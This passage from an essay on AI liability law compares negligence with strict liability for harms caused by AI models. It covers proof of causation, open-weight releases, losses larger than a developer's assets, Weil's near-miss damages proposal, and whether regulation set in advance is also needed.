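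Weil argues that victims will also struggle to prove that the carelessness caused their injury, because nobody can show how an extra round of tests would have changed a model's behaviour. Courts have sometimes made such proof easier. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit reasoned that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a court could find that the carelessness caused it.

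Strict liability doesn't help a victim who can't identify the model that caused the harm. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model it was. A developer that hosts its own model keeps records that could identify the model. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability could therefore reward a developer for publishing the weights, the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the choice to publish them could itself count as careless.

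The public also learns more from negligence suits, because lawyers have to investigate what a company knew and decided. The resulting bad publicity may deter companies more than the damages do. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think this justifies making victims with strong claims pay for the investigation.

Law firms' records of the claims they reject would be better evidence on this point. If firms often turn down people with serious injuries because experts would cost too much, negligence law is failing those people, even if the plaintiffs who reach court tend to win.

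### Better safeguards or less activity

In theory, a developer that can pay for all the harm it causes will buy the same known safeguards under negligence as under strict liability, namely those that cost less than the harm they prevent. Negligence requires these safeguards under the Hand formula, and strict liability makes buying them cheaper than paying for the harm. If accidents still happen, the developer pays for them under strict liability, while the victims bear the loss under negligence.

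Suppose 1,000 cold stores use the agent, and it causes one $300,000 accident a year despite every worthwhile safeguard. Strict liability would add $300 a year to the cost of serving each customer. If the agent saves each customer $2,000 of electricity a year, they will keep using it and the clinic will be paid. If it saves only $200, the developer will have to withdraw it, which is a good result because the accidents cost more than the agent saves.

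Strict liability also rewards a developer for inventing a safeguard that no jury would have known to require. If the new safeguard prevented half of those accidents, it would save the developer $150,000 a year in damages. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard of care would save nothing in damages, though it might win customers.

These calculations assume that customers receive nearly all the benefit. That assumption fails for vaccines, because each vaccinated person also protects others. Ramakrishnan thinks liability, including strict product liability, probably forced some useful vaccines off the American market. He cites research finding that vaccine development flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability.

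If one state adopted strict liability, researchers could compare it with other states to see whether developers there improved their agents' safeguards, raised prices or removed useful features. The comparison would be imperfect, since a developer might change its agent everywhere to satisfy one state. Researchers would also need to count the benefits lost to people who weren't customers, which are much harder to measure than prices.

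### Losses too large to pay

Neither rule works well if the harm is larger than everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last column adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected loss under strict liability, given that it can't lose more than $5 billion.

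| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Bankruptcy limits the developer's losses, so it has little reason to pay for better protection.

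Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive, because good safeguards might save it from liability and therefore from bankruptcy. His numbers support this only if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer would then choose that programme, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, which prevents a further $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. If the jury insisted on that, the developer would do better to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

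The developer's wealth matters more here than the choice between negligence and strict liability. The developer would need assets of about $30 billion before it chose the comprehensive programme under negligence, and about $37.5 billion under strict liability. Limited assets could also weaken the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, because it applies only to catastrophes, the losses a developer is least likely to be able to pay for.

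AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses Weil's solution, which is to let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" events, meaning smaller disasters that could have been much worse. Courts would award punitive damages that reflected the larger risk. If a certain kind of failure causes 100 small accidents for every $200 billion catastrophe, adding $2 billion to the damages for each small accident would make developers pay for the catastrophe in advance.

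This would work only if small accidents came before catastrophes and somebody could estimate the ratio between them. At ten small accidents per catastrophe, each award would have to be $20 billion, which would itself bankrupt the developer in Ramakrishnan's example. If investigators recorded near misses and estimated how much worse each could have been, it would be easier to tell whether the proposal is practical. Regulators would also need to compare developers' assets and insurance with the losses their models could cause.

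The threat of a ruinous judgment can even make a developer more reckless. A company that expects a judgment to bankrupt it has little more to lose by taking another risk, such as rushing out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Rules set in advance

Such losses are one reason Ramakrishnan concludes that neither liability rule can replace regulation that applies before anyone is hurt. Another is that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating their own risks.

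This is a change from 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. At the time, he thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

Legislators could use liability to support such rules. For example, Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer should pay extra damages if it injures someone after failing to hire competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay with their own money. But he doubts these measures would be enough by themselves.

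Kevin Frazier objects in an AI Frontiers commentary that it is also too early to rely heavily on tort law. He worries that judges without technical expertise would shape the industry in ways nobody intended, and he wants Congress to set uniform rules instead. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state laws before Congress has replaced them would risk leaving a regulatory vacuum.

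Some senators want both liability and advance rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By contrast, the Senate Judiciary Committee summary of the AI LEAD Act presents not prescribing safety steps as an advantage, because companies could keep innovating while liability encouraged them to be careful.

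Even the Trump administration hasn't relied on lawsuits alone. According to Stanciuc, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and fix any harm.

Rules set in advance could stop a developer from releasing an agent that it hadn't tested properly. But the clinic wouldn't get compensation for its vaccines under such rules, because the developer in that case did test its agent properly. Legislators would still have to decide whether the clinic or the developer should bear the loss.
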